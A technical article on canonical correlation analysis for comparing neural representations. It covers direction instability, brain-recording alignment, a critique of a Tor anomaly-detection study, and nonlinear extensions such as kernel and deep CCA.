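The signs of a canonical pair are arbitrary, so two refits on almost identical data can return directions 179° apart. In their review, Bykhovskaya and Gorin suggest thinking of canonical variables as lines instead of vectors, and two lines at 179° are only 1° apart. Any angle above 90° should therefore be folded by subtracting it from 180°. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) follows the usual convention in numerical analysis, which restricts the angle to between 0° and 90° from the start.

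Even a folded angle is hard to judge without knowing the number of dimensions. Two random lines are typically 45° apart in a plane but about 83° apart in 32 dimensions, so a given angle threshold is easier to exceed by chance in a large layer than in a small one.

The angle between weight vectors also depends on how the units are scaled. If the first layer's variate is s on Monday and an equal mixture of a and s on Tuesday, the two variates are 45° apart. If the loud unit outputs 10a, Tuesday's weights on that unit and the unit carrying s are in the ratio 0.1 to 1, and the angle between the two days' weight vectors is only 5.7°. If the loud unit outputs 0.1a, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the angle is 84.3°. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, measure angles between variates because natural scales are rare in real data and these angles don't depend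 on the scales or on the correlations within a layer.

Redundant units cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of two near-copies, s and s + 0.01d, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (5, −4) are 39° apart, but their variates are only 2.3° apart.

**Near-tied correlations.** The most serious problem affects the variates as well as the weights. If the first and second canonical correlations are nearly equal, a tiny change in the data can decide which combination comes first. Take two layers whose top two correlations are 0.9992 and 0.9990. In whitened coordinates aligned with the canonical variates, the matrix M of covariances between the two sides has these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now let a small disturbance put 0.001 in both off-diagonal positions. The top direction on each side turns by an angle φ, where

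tan 2φ = 2 × 0.001 / (0.9992 − 0.9990) = 10

which makes φ about 42°. (No correlation can exceed 1, so a real disturbance of this size would also have to lower the diagonal values slightly. Lowering both by the same amount leaves the angle unchanged.) If the second correlation were 0.90, the same disturbance would turn the top direction by only 0.6°.

The disturbance in this example is symmetric, with the same value in both off-diagonal positions. If it were antisymmetric, with 0.001 in one position and −0.001 in the other, the directions would turn by only about 0.03°. A random disturbance generally has both a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and the symmetric part causes nearly all the rotation.

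The direction can even jump by 90°. If s has a correlation of 0.9992 and r has 0.9990 on Monday, and the two values swap on Tuesday, the first direction moves from s to r while ρ1 stays the same. Both signals are shared almost exactly as strongly as before, but θ alone would suggest a complete change.

### How far can a small disturbance turn a direction?

A theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970 gives a general limit. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a convenient version for symmetric matrices:

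sin θ ≤ 2 × disturbance / gap

The disturbance is the greatest length that the change in the matrix can give to a vector of length 1. The gap is the distance from the direction's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue. A similar bound holds for singular vectors, which is the form that CCA needs, with the gap taken between squared singular values. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a bound with the same basic dependence, proportional to the disturbance and inversely proportional to the gap.

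For correlations of 0.9992 and 0.90, the simple version limits the rotation to 1.2°, twice the actual 0.6°. For 0.9992 and 0.9990, the right-hand side is 10, and since a sine never exceeds 1, the bound allows any rotation. The bound is useful for showing that a direction is stable, but not for predicting how far an unstable one will turn.

*Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) improves the bound for moderate gaps if the disturbance is not strongly correlated with the original matrix. Random noise may meet that condition, but a systematic shift in the data might not.

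The two layers' canonical directions can also differ in stability. Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, derive separate bounds for each side and apply them to CCA. They show that in some settings only one side's canonical directions can be estimated accurately, which is more likely when the layers have very different widths. A small θ in one layer is no evidence that the other layer's direction is stable, so both angles are worth reporting.

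Sampling error disturbs the directions only slightly when the correlations are close to 1, because there is little noise between the paired variates. With 10,500 independent Gaussian inputs, the standard large-sample formula gives an error of about 3° for the pair at 0.9992 and 0.9990. Sampling error would produce a rotation of 42° only if the gap between the correlations were much smaller or many other correlations were also close to the top. A slight real shift in the data could produce that rotation much more easily.

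For wide layers and weaker correlations, sampling error alone can make canonical directions appear to rotate. Bykhovskaya and Gorin work through a case with 1,000 units in one layer, 1,500 in the other, 8,000 inputs and one shared signal with a true correlation of 0.7. The estimated variates are about 25° and 28° from the true ones. Two refits on separate batches would have unrelated errors, so the narrower layer's two estimates would typically be at least 35° apart, even though nothing had changed.

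### Better ways to measure change

One remedy is to apply each time point's first direction to activations on the same reference set of inputs, then correlate the resulting variates. The angle is the arccosine of the absolute value of this correlation. Taking the absolute value removes the arbitrary sign, and the scale of the units no longer matters. For the near-copies above, the angle would be 2.3° instead of 39°.

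This also works for a network in training if the same inputs go through both versions. In the Monday and Tuesday example, the second layer's weight vectors were identical, but its variates on the same inputs are s + e and r + e. These variates share only the noise e, so their correlation is just 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78°.

If the data shift between Monday and Tuesday, a set of reference inputs from Monday may contain none of the new cases, so it would be sensible to include inputs from both days.

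A common reference set doesn't solve the problem of near-ties, because the variates themselves change places. To handle near-ties, one can measure the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the first k variates at each time point. If the top three correlations are 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.90, the disturbance described above turns the first direction by 42° within the plane of the first two, but the plane itself does not move. Yu and colleagues' bound for subspaces depends on the gap between the first k correlations and the rest, which is 0.099 here, so any disturbance of size 0.001 would tilt the plane by less than 2°.

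The number k should fall at a clear gap in the spectrum, since otherwise the same instability returns at the edge of the group. If there is no clear gap, it may be better to compare the full spectra instead of the directions.

To estimate how much the angle varies when nothing has changed, one can split a single day's inputs into two random halves, run CCA on each and measure the angle between the resulting canonical directions. This baseline is somewhat too high because each half has more sampling error than the full day, but a rotation that doesn't exceed it is not good evidence of change.

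### Which directions settle during training?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether canonical directions that settle early in training stay settled. They used an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and language models trained on two collections of text. The language models were recurrent, meaning that they process text one word at a time. In each network, the researchers ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through. They kept the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest, then compared each group with the whole layer at other times in training, without measuring any angles.

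The directions that had settled early remained strongly correlated with the layer for the rest of training, while the other group soon became uncorrelated with it. Since each group contained 100 directions, near-ties within a group could not affect the result much. The selection method guarantees a difference between the groups at the halfway point, where the graphs show an artificial spike in the unstable group, but it does not guarantee a difference later. The later measurements are therefore evidence that some directions are more stable than others.

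Morcos and colleagues took this as support for treating the unstable directions as noise, which is the idea behind PWCCA. Their interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a feature that matters for only a few inputs could also change late in training without much effect on overall accuracy. Removing the unstable directions and measuring accuracy again would be a more direct test.

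They also built a recurrent network whose hidden state, the set of activations carried from one step to the next, receives no input and rotates at each step. The states at different steps are dissimilar by cosine and Euclidean distance but equivalent under CCA, because each is an exact linear transformation of the others. Every canonical correlation is tied at 1, so the choice of first direction is arbitrary and θ would be meaningless, even though the state is rotating. CCA is designed to ignore rotation of a representation, which is different from rotation of a canonical direction.

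Morcos and colleagues used CCA to compare the hidden states of trained language models at different positions in 20-step stretches of text. They found little similarity except near the end of the stretch, and they interpret this as nonlinear change. But each comparison paired states that followed different words, so some of the dissimilarity may come from the words. When they repeated the same input at every step, similarity was high if the repetition began early in the text but much lower if it began late. The network's earlier inputs therefore seem to affect the similarity too.

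### Aligning brain recordings across days

Electrodes implanted in an animal's brain for months may pick up different neurons over time. When they do, the weights from two days refer to different cells, and the angle between them has no meaning. Researchers can still use CCA to align the recordings, and then the rotation is something to remove.

*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from six monkeys on 137 days in total, over periods of three weeks to two years. The monkeys repeatedly moved a handle from a central point to one of several targets. For each day, Gallego and colleagues reduced the activity of roughly a hundred neurons to between 8 and 15 principal components, depending on the brain area, then arranged the data so that matching rows came from the same moment in a movement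 to the same target. CCA between two days gave a linear map from the later day's components to the earlier day's.

To judge the result, they averaged the four highest canonical correlations and divided by the same average for two sets of trials from a single day. For one implant in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement, this ratio was 0.93 after alignment and 0.38 without it. The same-day average is a useful ceiling because it includes the ordinary variation between movements.

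They also trained decoders, which are models that predict behaviour from neural activity. A hand-velocity decoder trained on one day worked almost as well on aligned data from another day as a decoder trained on that other day. Decoders that used the recorded neurons directly got much worse over time. In one example from the premotor cortex, a classifier predicted which of eight targets the movement was towards, using activity mostly from before the movement began. It was correct 73% of the time on the day it was trained. On another day, it was correct 54% of the time after alignment, compared with 23% for a classifier that used the neurons directly. Guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

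This method freezes the decoder but refits the alignment, so it still needs some data from the new day, including which target each trial had.

Gallego and colleagues discuss the worry that CCA might be "too powerful" and make unstable activity look stable. In one control, they distorted a day's activity with a nonlinear transformation, and the alignment became much worse. In another, they simulated neurons that responded only to the direction and speed of movement, and these populations also aligned less well than the real ones. The controls make it unlikely that CCA could align just any two recordings of the same movement, but they cannot rule out a linear change in the brain's own activity, which CCA would remove along with the effect of recording different neurons. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is hard to judge how likely such a change is.

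If the canonical directions did rotate over time, the rotation might matter to the brain. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, studied mice whose neural activity drifted over days and weeks with no obvious change in behaviour. The drift was limited in a way that made behaviour easier to read out with a weighted sum of neurons, but part of the drift still steadily degraded a readout with fixed weights. A high correlation after alignment would not show this degradation.

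CCA can also align activity well when it occupies different subspaces. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* (2025) compared monkeys performing an action with the same monkeys watching it. The activity moved through distinct subspaces in the two conditions, yet CCA could align the trajectories. So alignment is evidence that the same pattern is present in both sets of activity, but not that the neurons represent it in the same way.

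Later studies extended the approach. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable over several years in humans* (2024) aligned recordings made over 1,106 and 871 days from two people who imagined moving an arm. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) compared different animals and added a lower reference level by shuffling the targets and taking random time windows. Having both upper and lower reference levels makes it much easier to tell whether a correlation of, say, 0.6 is high or low.

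### A rotation alarm for the Tor network

Chhabra's study uses rotation as a warning signal in Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that pass internet traffic along to hide who is communicating with whom. Each relay publishes information such as its bandwidth, location and time since its last restart. Chhabra gives this information to two models and compares their representations of the relays each day, hoping that a change in what the models agree on will reveal a disruption.

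One model is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its own input, which turns 17 features of each relay into 32 latent values. The other is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns which combinations of features are probable. It has 32 hidden units and takes 191 features, including those 17. CCA treats each relay as an input and the two sets of 32 values as the two representations. The study covers 67 daily windows between January 19 and April 21, 2026. The paper calls them consecutive, but 15 daily snapshots are missing in the second half of March, so an angle measured across that gap would span about two weeks.

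On real data, ρ1 was 0.9992. As a baseline, Chhabra passed random Gaussian noise through the same trained models 1,000 times, and ρ1 averaged 0.509, with a maximum of 0.614. The real-data value is 16.8 standard deviations above this average, and Chhabra concludes that the agreement is a genuine property of the relays.

But two unrelated representations would give a ρ1 well below 0.509. With about 10,500 relays (the usual number before a surge in February) and 32 dimensions on each side, independent Gaussian noise would produce about 0.11. The likely reason for the difference is that both models received the same random values for the 17 features, which would make their outputs related. Another possibility is that each run used far fewer samples, since independent noise with about 460 samples would also give a value near 0.51.

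If both models did receive the same noise, the baseline measures how much they agree on inputs with no structure. The comparison then shows that real relay data increase this agreement, but not that the agreement concerns anything important about the network. For instance, two models that both encode a relay's bandwidth could easily reach a ρ1 near 1. Shuffling the relays in one model's output would give a proper baseline for unrelated representations.

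Chhabra first used a frozen fit, but its ρ1 fell to 0.000 within days as the number of relays rose from about 10,500 to about 19,640. Chhabra attributes such a collapse to the two spaces sharing "no meaningful variance structure" and instead refits in each window.

The refits are strong evidence against that explanation. They gave correlations of about 0.999, and even on February 20, the day of a confirmed disruption, ρ1 dropped by only 0.0017. If the two spaces had shared nothing, a refit would have given a correlation close to the chance level, which is about 0.08 for 19,640 relays. The two spaces were still strongly correlated along new directions after the old ones stopped working.

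A shift in the data could explain this. Chhabra traced 7,600 of the new relays to a single operator, and they all had identical bandwidth settings. Such an influx changes which features vary most, and frozen weights can then pick up variation that used to be negligible, as in the example where a became fifty times more variable. A simple test would be to apply the frozen directions only to relays present before the surge. If the correlation remained high among those relays, the new ones would be responsible for the collapse.

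Saturated units are another possible cause. Chhabra reports that extreme bandwidth values pushed the Boltzmann machine's hidden units to the ends of their range, which made their outputs "unusable". Another alarm in the system therefore does not use the hidden units, but according to the paper, CCA still does. If the units in the frozen weighted sum became constant, the sum would have no variance and its correlation would be undefined, though some programs would return zero. A refit could still find a correlation by weighting units that continued to vary.

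The value of 0.000 slightly favours this second explanation. Two unrelated weighted sums over 19,640 relays would typically correlate at about 0.006 by chance, and their correlation would round to 0.000 only about 6% of the time. Measuring the variance of each hidden unit during the surge would settle the question.

With refits in place, Chhabra set an alarm for any rotation angle θ above 60°. Its false-positive rate was 49%, so Chhabra rejects it as an alarm on its own and keeps it only as a supporting signal. Chhabra reports testing the main alarms on 24 stable windows, but no whole number of false alarms out of 24 gives 49%, since 11 would be 46% and 12 would be 50%. The rate may instead come from the full period, because alarms in 33 of all 67 windows would give 49%.

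The rotation has several likely causes. The autoencoder spreads 17 features over 32 latent values, so many of those values probably carry overlapping information, and very different weights could give nearly the same variate. Both models also receive the same 17 features, so several canonical correlations may be close to 1 and nearly tied. Sampling error is a less likely cause because there are thousands of relays and most stay the same from one day to the next.

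Some of the alarms may also come from the arbitrary signs of the canonical directions. For April 3, the paper lists an angle of 109.74°, which could not occur if the angles were folded to at most 90°. Folding gives 70.26°, which would still trigger the alarm, but any raw angle above 120° would fold to less than 60° and no longer trigger one.

The only externally confirmed event was on February 20, when a configuration problem at Cloudflare made some blocks of addresses unreachable. θ was 67.13° that day, and Chhabra counts the rotation as part of the evidence that the system detected the event. But the rotation alarm goes off on about half of all days, so it adds very little to that evidence. Even if it always went off during real disruptions, it would only about double the odds that one was taking place. A separate measure that does not use CCA is much better evidence, because it was 4.38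 standard deviations below its normal level and had no false positives in the 24 stable windows.

Chhabra suggests that future work use a form of CCA with a fixed reference, so that rotation could be summed over several days as an early warning. Summing the current angles would mostly add up noise. A more promising version would apply each day's directions to a fixed set of relays and compare the subspaces of the first several variates. The baseline would be the angle between two random halves of the same day's data.

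## What does CCA miss when the shared structure is not linear?

In the running example, the second layer carries the shared signal s in the same form as the first, with only noise added. CCA finds s because the two copies are linearly related. It can find only linear relations, since it uses only the covariances within and between the layers. If the second layer carried a nonlinear function of s, the covariances might capture only part of the relation, or none of it.

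### Complete dependence with zero correlation

Suppose one layer has a single unit that outputs x, the other has a single unit that outputs y = x², and the values of x are symmetric about zero. Then x determines y exactly. But the covariance of x and y is the average of x³, which is zero because the positive and negative values cancel, so CCA returns ρ1 = 0.

The table shows this for the running example. The first layer is still (10a, s), all signals are Gaussian, and only the quiet unit of the second layer changes.

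| Quiet unit of the second layer | Inputs | ρ1 |
|---|---|---|
| s + e | all | 0.894 |
| s³ + e | all | 0.77 |
| s² + e | all | 0 |
| s² + e | only those with s above zero | 0.88 |

CCA still finds most of the cubic relation, because a cube rises steadily and a straight line fits it fairly well. It misses the square completely when s takes both signs, but not when s is always positive. CCA can therefore detect or miss a nonlinear relation depending on the choice of inputs, even if neither network changes.

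CCA can also miss a nonlinear relationship between layers whose outputs lie on a circle. Let θ be a uniformly distributed angle, and let the two layers output (cos θ, sin θ) and (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). The product cos θ cos 2θ equals ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), which averages to zero around the circle. The other three products also average to zero, so both canonical correlations are zero. Yet the first layer's output determines the second's, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 and sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ.

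Both of these relations lose information in one direction, because x and −x have the same square, and doubling an angle gives the same result for θ and θ + 180°. But CCA can also miss a relation in which each layer determines the other. For example, two networks might each place the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. The first uses calendar order, and the second doubles each day's angle, which gives the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Each day has its own position in both layers, so either layer determines the other, but every canonical correlation is zero if all days are equally common.

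### When the correlations are enough

If all the units of both layers are jointly Gaussian, the canonical correlations describe the whole relation, because jointly Gaussian quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent. The canonical pairs are then independent of one another, which is why the mutual information I, in bits, is a sum over them:

I = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

A correlation of 0.3 contributes 0.07 bits, and 0.9992 contributes 4.6 bits. If every ρᵢ is zero, the layers are independent.

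The formula gives zero bits for the two weekday circles, although the layers share log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. It can also fail when each layer is Gaussian on its own. Suppose x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x when x lies between −1.54 and 1.54 and −x otherwise. Then y is also Gaussian, and x and y determine each other, but their correlation is almost exactly zero.

### Why compare linearly at all?

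The usual defence of CCA is that the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums. If one layer holds s and the other holds only s², no weighted sum of the first will give s², and the network needs further computation to get it. A low correlation then correctly indicates that a linear readout can't get the same things from both layers.

This defence is incomplete because most layers apply a nonlinearity after taking the weighted sums. A rectified unit whose weights point at Monday's position on the circle, with a threshold of 0.8, responds only to Monday, since the neighbouring days reach just 0.62. Such a unit can pick out Monday on either weekday circle. The next layers of the two networks could therefore have identical outputs even though CCA finds nothing in common between the current layers.

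A stronger argument comes from networks whose last layer is fixed up to a linear map by what they predict. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for models that assign probabilities in the following way:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′))

Here f(x) is the representation of the input x just before the final linear step, g(y) is a vector for the label or next word y, and the sum runs over all possible labels y′. The family includes ordinary image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and BERT.

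The proof compares two labels, A and B. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves (g(A) − g(B))ᵀf(x). If a second network with functions f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities for every input, the corresponding expression must have the same value:

(g(A) − g(B))ᵀf(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B))ᵀf′(x)

Let M be the number of units in the last layer. Collecting M such pairs of labels gives Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between label vectors. If L and L′ are invertible, f′(x) is an invertible linear transformation of f(x), and all the canonical correlations between the two last layers are 1.

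Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of M independent differences the diversity condition, which needs at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 tokens and between 768 and 1,600 units. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer does not, because ten classes give only nine independent differences. Two such classifiers with identical predictions must agree on nine weighted sums, so nine of their canonical correlations generally equal 1, but the theorem does not constrain the other 503.

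They also tested how closely trained networks match the theorem's prediction. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional last layer, the mean canonical correlation between two networks rose to nearly its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images, the mean correlation rose with more training data and as the number of hidden units increased from 64 to 8,192.

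Finally, they compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences, using SVCCA with 16 to 768 components. The last layers were much more similar than three earlier layers, as one would expect from the argument. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since the four models differ in width and make different predictions.

### When similar predictions are not enough

The theorem requires identical predictions, which separately trained networks never have. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee the theorem's conclusion. They measure the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and gives little weight to outcomes that are very unlikely under the first set.

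If each network in the weekday example has one readout vector of length R per day, pointing at that day's position on its circle, both networks give the correct day the highest probability and differ only in how they rank the wrong days. For Monday, the next most likely days are Tuesday and Sunday in the first network but Thursday and Friday in the second. With R = 3, the correct day has a probability of 59%, and the KL divergence between the networks is about 1.0. With R = 30, that probability is above 99.99%, and the divergence falls to 0.0006. Changing R does not move the positions on the circles, so every canonical correlation is zero in both cases.

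Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result with a similar rearrangement. In their simulation, lengthening the readout vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Ordinary training pushes networks in this direction because it rewards high confidence in the correct label, and the ranking of very unlikely labels has little effect on the loss.

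Rearrangements also occur in practice. In one experiment, CIFAR-10 classifiers had a last layer with only two dimensions. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks was 0.55, although their test losses were almost equal at 1.19 and 1.18. This pair is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the networks' predictions was about 1.1, so the predictions were not nearly identical.

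The example is also unusual because it fits seven days into only two dimensions. In six dimensions, the days can all be equally far from one another, and every reordering of them is then a linear map, which CCA ignores. The problem is more likely when there are many labels and few dimensions. Language models have far more tokens than units, but separately trained models may still arrange their tokens similarly because they learn from similar text.

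Two networks with close output probabilities are guaranteed to have similar representations if the measure of closeness gives enough weight to improbable labels. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on the variance of differences in log-probability, so a change from one in a million to one in a billion is large. If this distance is ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the last layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the layer. That measure cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.00065 for 768 units. Their CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for the bound to be informative. In small synthetic tasks, though, networks with 256 units per layer were closer by this distance than networks with 16, and had more similar representations.

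*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound using the difference between the networks' logits, the scores they turn into probabilities. It also derives a bound from the KL divergence, provided that no probability falls below a minimum τ. This second bound contains the factor |log τ|/√τ, which is 46 when τ is 1% and about 14,000 when τ is one in a million. Language models assign tiny probabilities to most tokens, so the KL bound is probably too loose to be useful for them.

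All of these theorems concern the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the same question for intermediate layers as an open problem. Most comparisons of networks involve intermediate layers, where the case for linear comparison depends on the weaker argument about readouts.

### Circles in language models

The weekday circle occurs in real language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They started from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. They grouped entries that point in similar directions and examined the activations that each group accounts for. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles. Their interventions on Mistral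 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Under one definition, a feature is truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The two coordinates of a circle are uncorrelated but not independent, because knowing cos θ leaves only two possible values for sin θ. CCA uses only covariances, which do not capture this dependence, so it treats the two coordinates as unrelated directions.

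CCA can still match circular features, because a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues call their features linear in that sense. If two networks both arrange the days in calendar order at equal distances, CCA matches the planes perfectly and returns two correlations of 1, however either network rotates or stretches its circle. These correlations are harder to interpret, because ρ1 covers only one of the two directions the feature needs, and the first canonical direction could be any line in the plane.

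CCA can miss what two networks share when they encode it in different shapes. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used prompts that expressed varying degrees of doubt between two days, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". As the doubt grew, activations moved towards the centre of the circle of days, by 21–27% at an even split, and hardly at all along the arc between the two days. The distance from the centre therefore reflects confidence. If another network stored that confidence in a dedicated unit, CCA would find no correlation between that unit and the circle, for the same reason that it misses x².

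Their main finding is that the circle behaves like seven separate states rather than a continuous scale. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect of each step on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each day and large between days. Time of day, an obvious candidate for what the gaps between days encode, lies almost entirely outside the circle's plane. Moving halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moves of the same size along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

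The later layers thus respond to the circle in steps, which contradicts a simple linear readout. This may matter little for CCA in practice, because CCA uses the activations that real inputs produce. In 32,799 web excerpts, these activations formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the preceding text causes in all seven days. A linear map between two networks then has to match only the seven clusters, not the arcs between them. Gupta and colleagues also cite work that traces circular arrangements to correlations in the training data, so separately trained models may well tend to arrange the days in the same order.

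### Adding nonlinear features

A simple remedy is to add nonlinear features to the layers and run ordinary CCA. If the second layer outputs (10b, s² + e), adding a unit s² to the first layer raises ρ1 from 0 to 0.94. In a real comparison nobody knows which feature to add, so one might add all squares and pairwise products, which gives a 100-unit layer 5,050 extra features. If both layers grow this much, ρ1 has to be 1 on 10,000 inputs, whatever the data. Keeping 20 principal components per layer before taking products gives 230 features, and the ρ1 expected by chance rises from 0.09 with the components alone to about 0.30.

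A kernel makes it possible to use many such features without listing them. It is a function that takes the activations u and v for two inputs and returns the dot product of their feature vectors. For a layer with two units, one example is

k(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)² = u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂²

which is the dot product of the features (u₁², √2 u₁u₂, u₂²) for the two inputs. On the circle (cos θ, sin θ), this kernel gives cos²(θ − θ′) = ½ + ½ cos(2θ − 2θ′). Centring removes the constant, and the rest is half the dot product of the points (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) and (cos 2θ′, sin 2θ′). The kernel has turned the first circle into the second, and CCA on these features would return two correlations of 1.

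The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), is more flexible. It corresponds to infinitely many features, and its width σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Kernel CCA computes a table of kernel values for each layer, with one row and one column per input. It centres these tables to give K and L, then finds weights α and β that maximise the correlation between Kα and Lβ. Each weight belongs to an input instead of a unit, so α and β each have n entries.

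That flexibility makes the method useless unless something limits it. With a Gaussian kernel, the table is invertible before centring as long as no two inputs have the same activations. Without centring, the weights K⁻¹z and L⁻¹z reproduce any column of numbers z, one per input, exactly on both sides, so the correlation is 1. Uurtio and colleagues reach the same result from the equations, which reduce to Iβ = ρ²β, where I is the identity matrix, so every correlation is 1. Centring removes only one dimension, so it does not prevent this.

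Kernel CCA can capture nonlinear shared structure, but without regularisation it is more prone to chance agreement than linear CCA. It would find a perfect correlation between two tables of random numbers, however many inputs they covered, because it adds a new weight for each new input. In linear CCA, chance agreement shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

Regularisation works much as it does in linear CCA, with constants c₁ and c₂ added to the diagonals of the two tables. Uurtio and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated observations in which the second dataset contains an exponential, a cube and a sign-reversed copy of variables in the first, each with noise. They set the widths to the median distance between observations and chose the constants by repeated cross-validation. The first three correlations were 0.95, 0.89 and 0.87. The test is fairly easy because exponentials and cubes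 rise steadily, so linear CCA would find correlations of about 0.75 for them. The regularised score also depends on the kernel, its width and both constants, which makes it hard to compare between studies, and it still needs a shuffled baseline.

**Local CCA.** A curved relation is nearly straight over a short enough distance. The function x² rises with a slope of 4 around x = 2 and falls with the same slope around x = −2. The two cancel in the overall covariance, but CCA finds a strong correlation in either neighbourhood. *Local Canonical Correlation Analysis for Nonlinear Common Variables Discovery* (Yair and Talmon, 2016) uses this to estimate how far apart two observations are in the variables that both datasets share, then combines these local distances into a single map of the shared variables. In the paper's experiments, the method worked on data with only a weak shared signal, where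 kernel CCA failed. The main obstacle for neural networks is that every neighbourhood needs many more inputs than the layer has units, which is hard to arrange when the layer has thousands.

Andrew and colleagues proposed deep CCA in 2013. It replaces the fixed kernel with two neural networks, one for each dataset, trained so that their outputs correlate as strongly as possible. The networks learn suitable features, but large ones can also memorise the inputs, so only a correlation on held-out data is good evidence of shared structure.

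Even a held-out correlation of 1 may be uninteresting when deep CCA compares two layers of the same network. Layer 10 is usually a fixed function of layer 3, computed by the layers between them. A deep CCA model that could reproduce that function would give a correlation of 1, however much the representation had changed between the two layers.

With nonlinear methods, it also matters which kind of similarity is being measured. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translating one model's activations into another's from finding concepts that match one to one. If all the maps are linear, both aims lead to the CCA solution. With sparse autoencoders, which are nonlinear, training for one aim did not reliably achieve the other. A high score from a nonlinear method could therefore mean only that translation is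 possible, not that the models use the same concepts.

### Why not use mutual information?

Mutual information seems to avoid the choice of features. It detects any kind of dependence, and invertible transformations of either layer, linear or not, don't change it. For the two weekday circles, it would be 2.81 bits regardless of the order in which each network arranged the days.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that this makes mutual information useless for comparing representations. Both layers are normally fixed functions of the same input, so their mutual information cannot exceed what either one retains about that input, and it mostly reflects how much they have kept. If every layer is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, the total amount of information in it. An untrained invertible network would therefore get the same score as a trained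 one, and so would the raw pixels.

The objection is convincing for whole layers without noise, because a network works by changing the form of information it already has. A useful measure therefore has to be sensitive to form. CCA at least has this sensitivity, since it treats s and s² as different.

### CCA as part of a larger operator

*Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* (Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman, 2026) describes linear and nonlinear CCA in one framework. Each unit is a function that assigns a number to every input. The weighted sums of a layer's p units form a small subset of the infinite-dimensional space of all functions of the input.

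The identity operator on that space leaves every function unchanged. A computer can't store its infinite matrix, so numerical analysts work with a finite section of it. Here, the finite section maps each function in the second layer's set to the part that the first layer's weighted sums can express. After whitening, its matrix is M, whose singular values are the canonical correlations.

The full identity operator has only singular values of 1, so a lower value means that part of a function lies outside the other layer's set. For s + e, that part is the 20% of the variance that comes from e, and for s² + e it is the whole function. Chowdhury and colleagues call this loss leakage or spectral pollution, terms from numerical analysis for errors caused by a poor choice of functions.

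The result uses the familiar matrix, so it adds no new measurement, but it shows how much a correlation depends on the choice of features. Adding s² to the first layer's set recovers most of s² + e. Kernel CCA and deep CCA enlarge both sets. Once each set contains every function on the recorded inputs, nothing is lost and every correlation is 1, so a canonical correlation is informative only because the sets are limited. Calling the loss an error also seems misleading when the aim is to compare two networks, since the comparison is then about the limits of each layer's set.

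Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same idea to the relation between prompts and responses. They took 220 prompts from each of three kinds of task, with responses from people and from four small language models. They embedded the prompts and responses with the same text-embedding model and kept 25 principal components for each.

| Task | ρ1 | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.979 | 0.787 |
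| Brainstorming | 0.964 | 0.706 |
| Creative writing | 0.959 | 0.680 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.635 | 0.303 |

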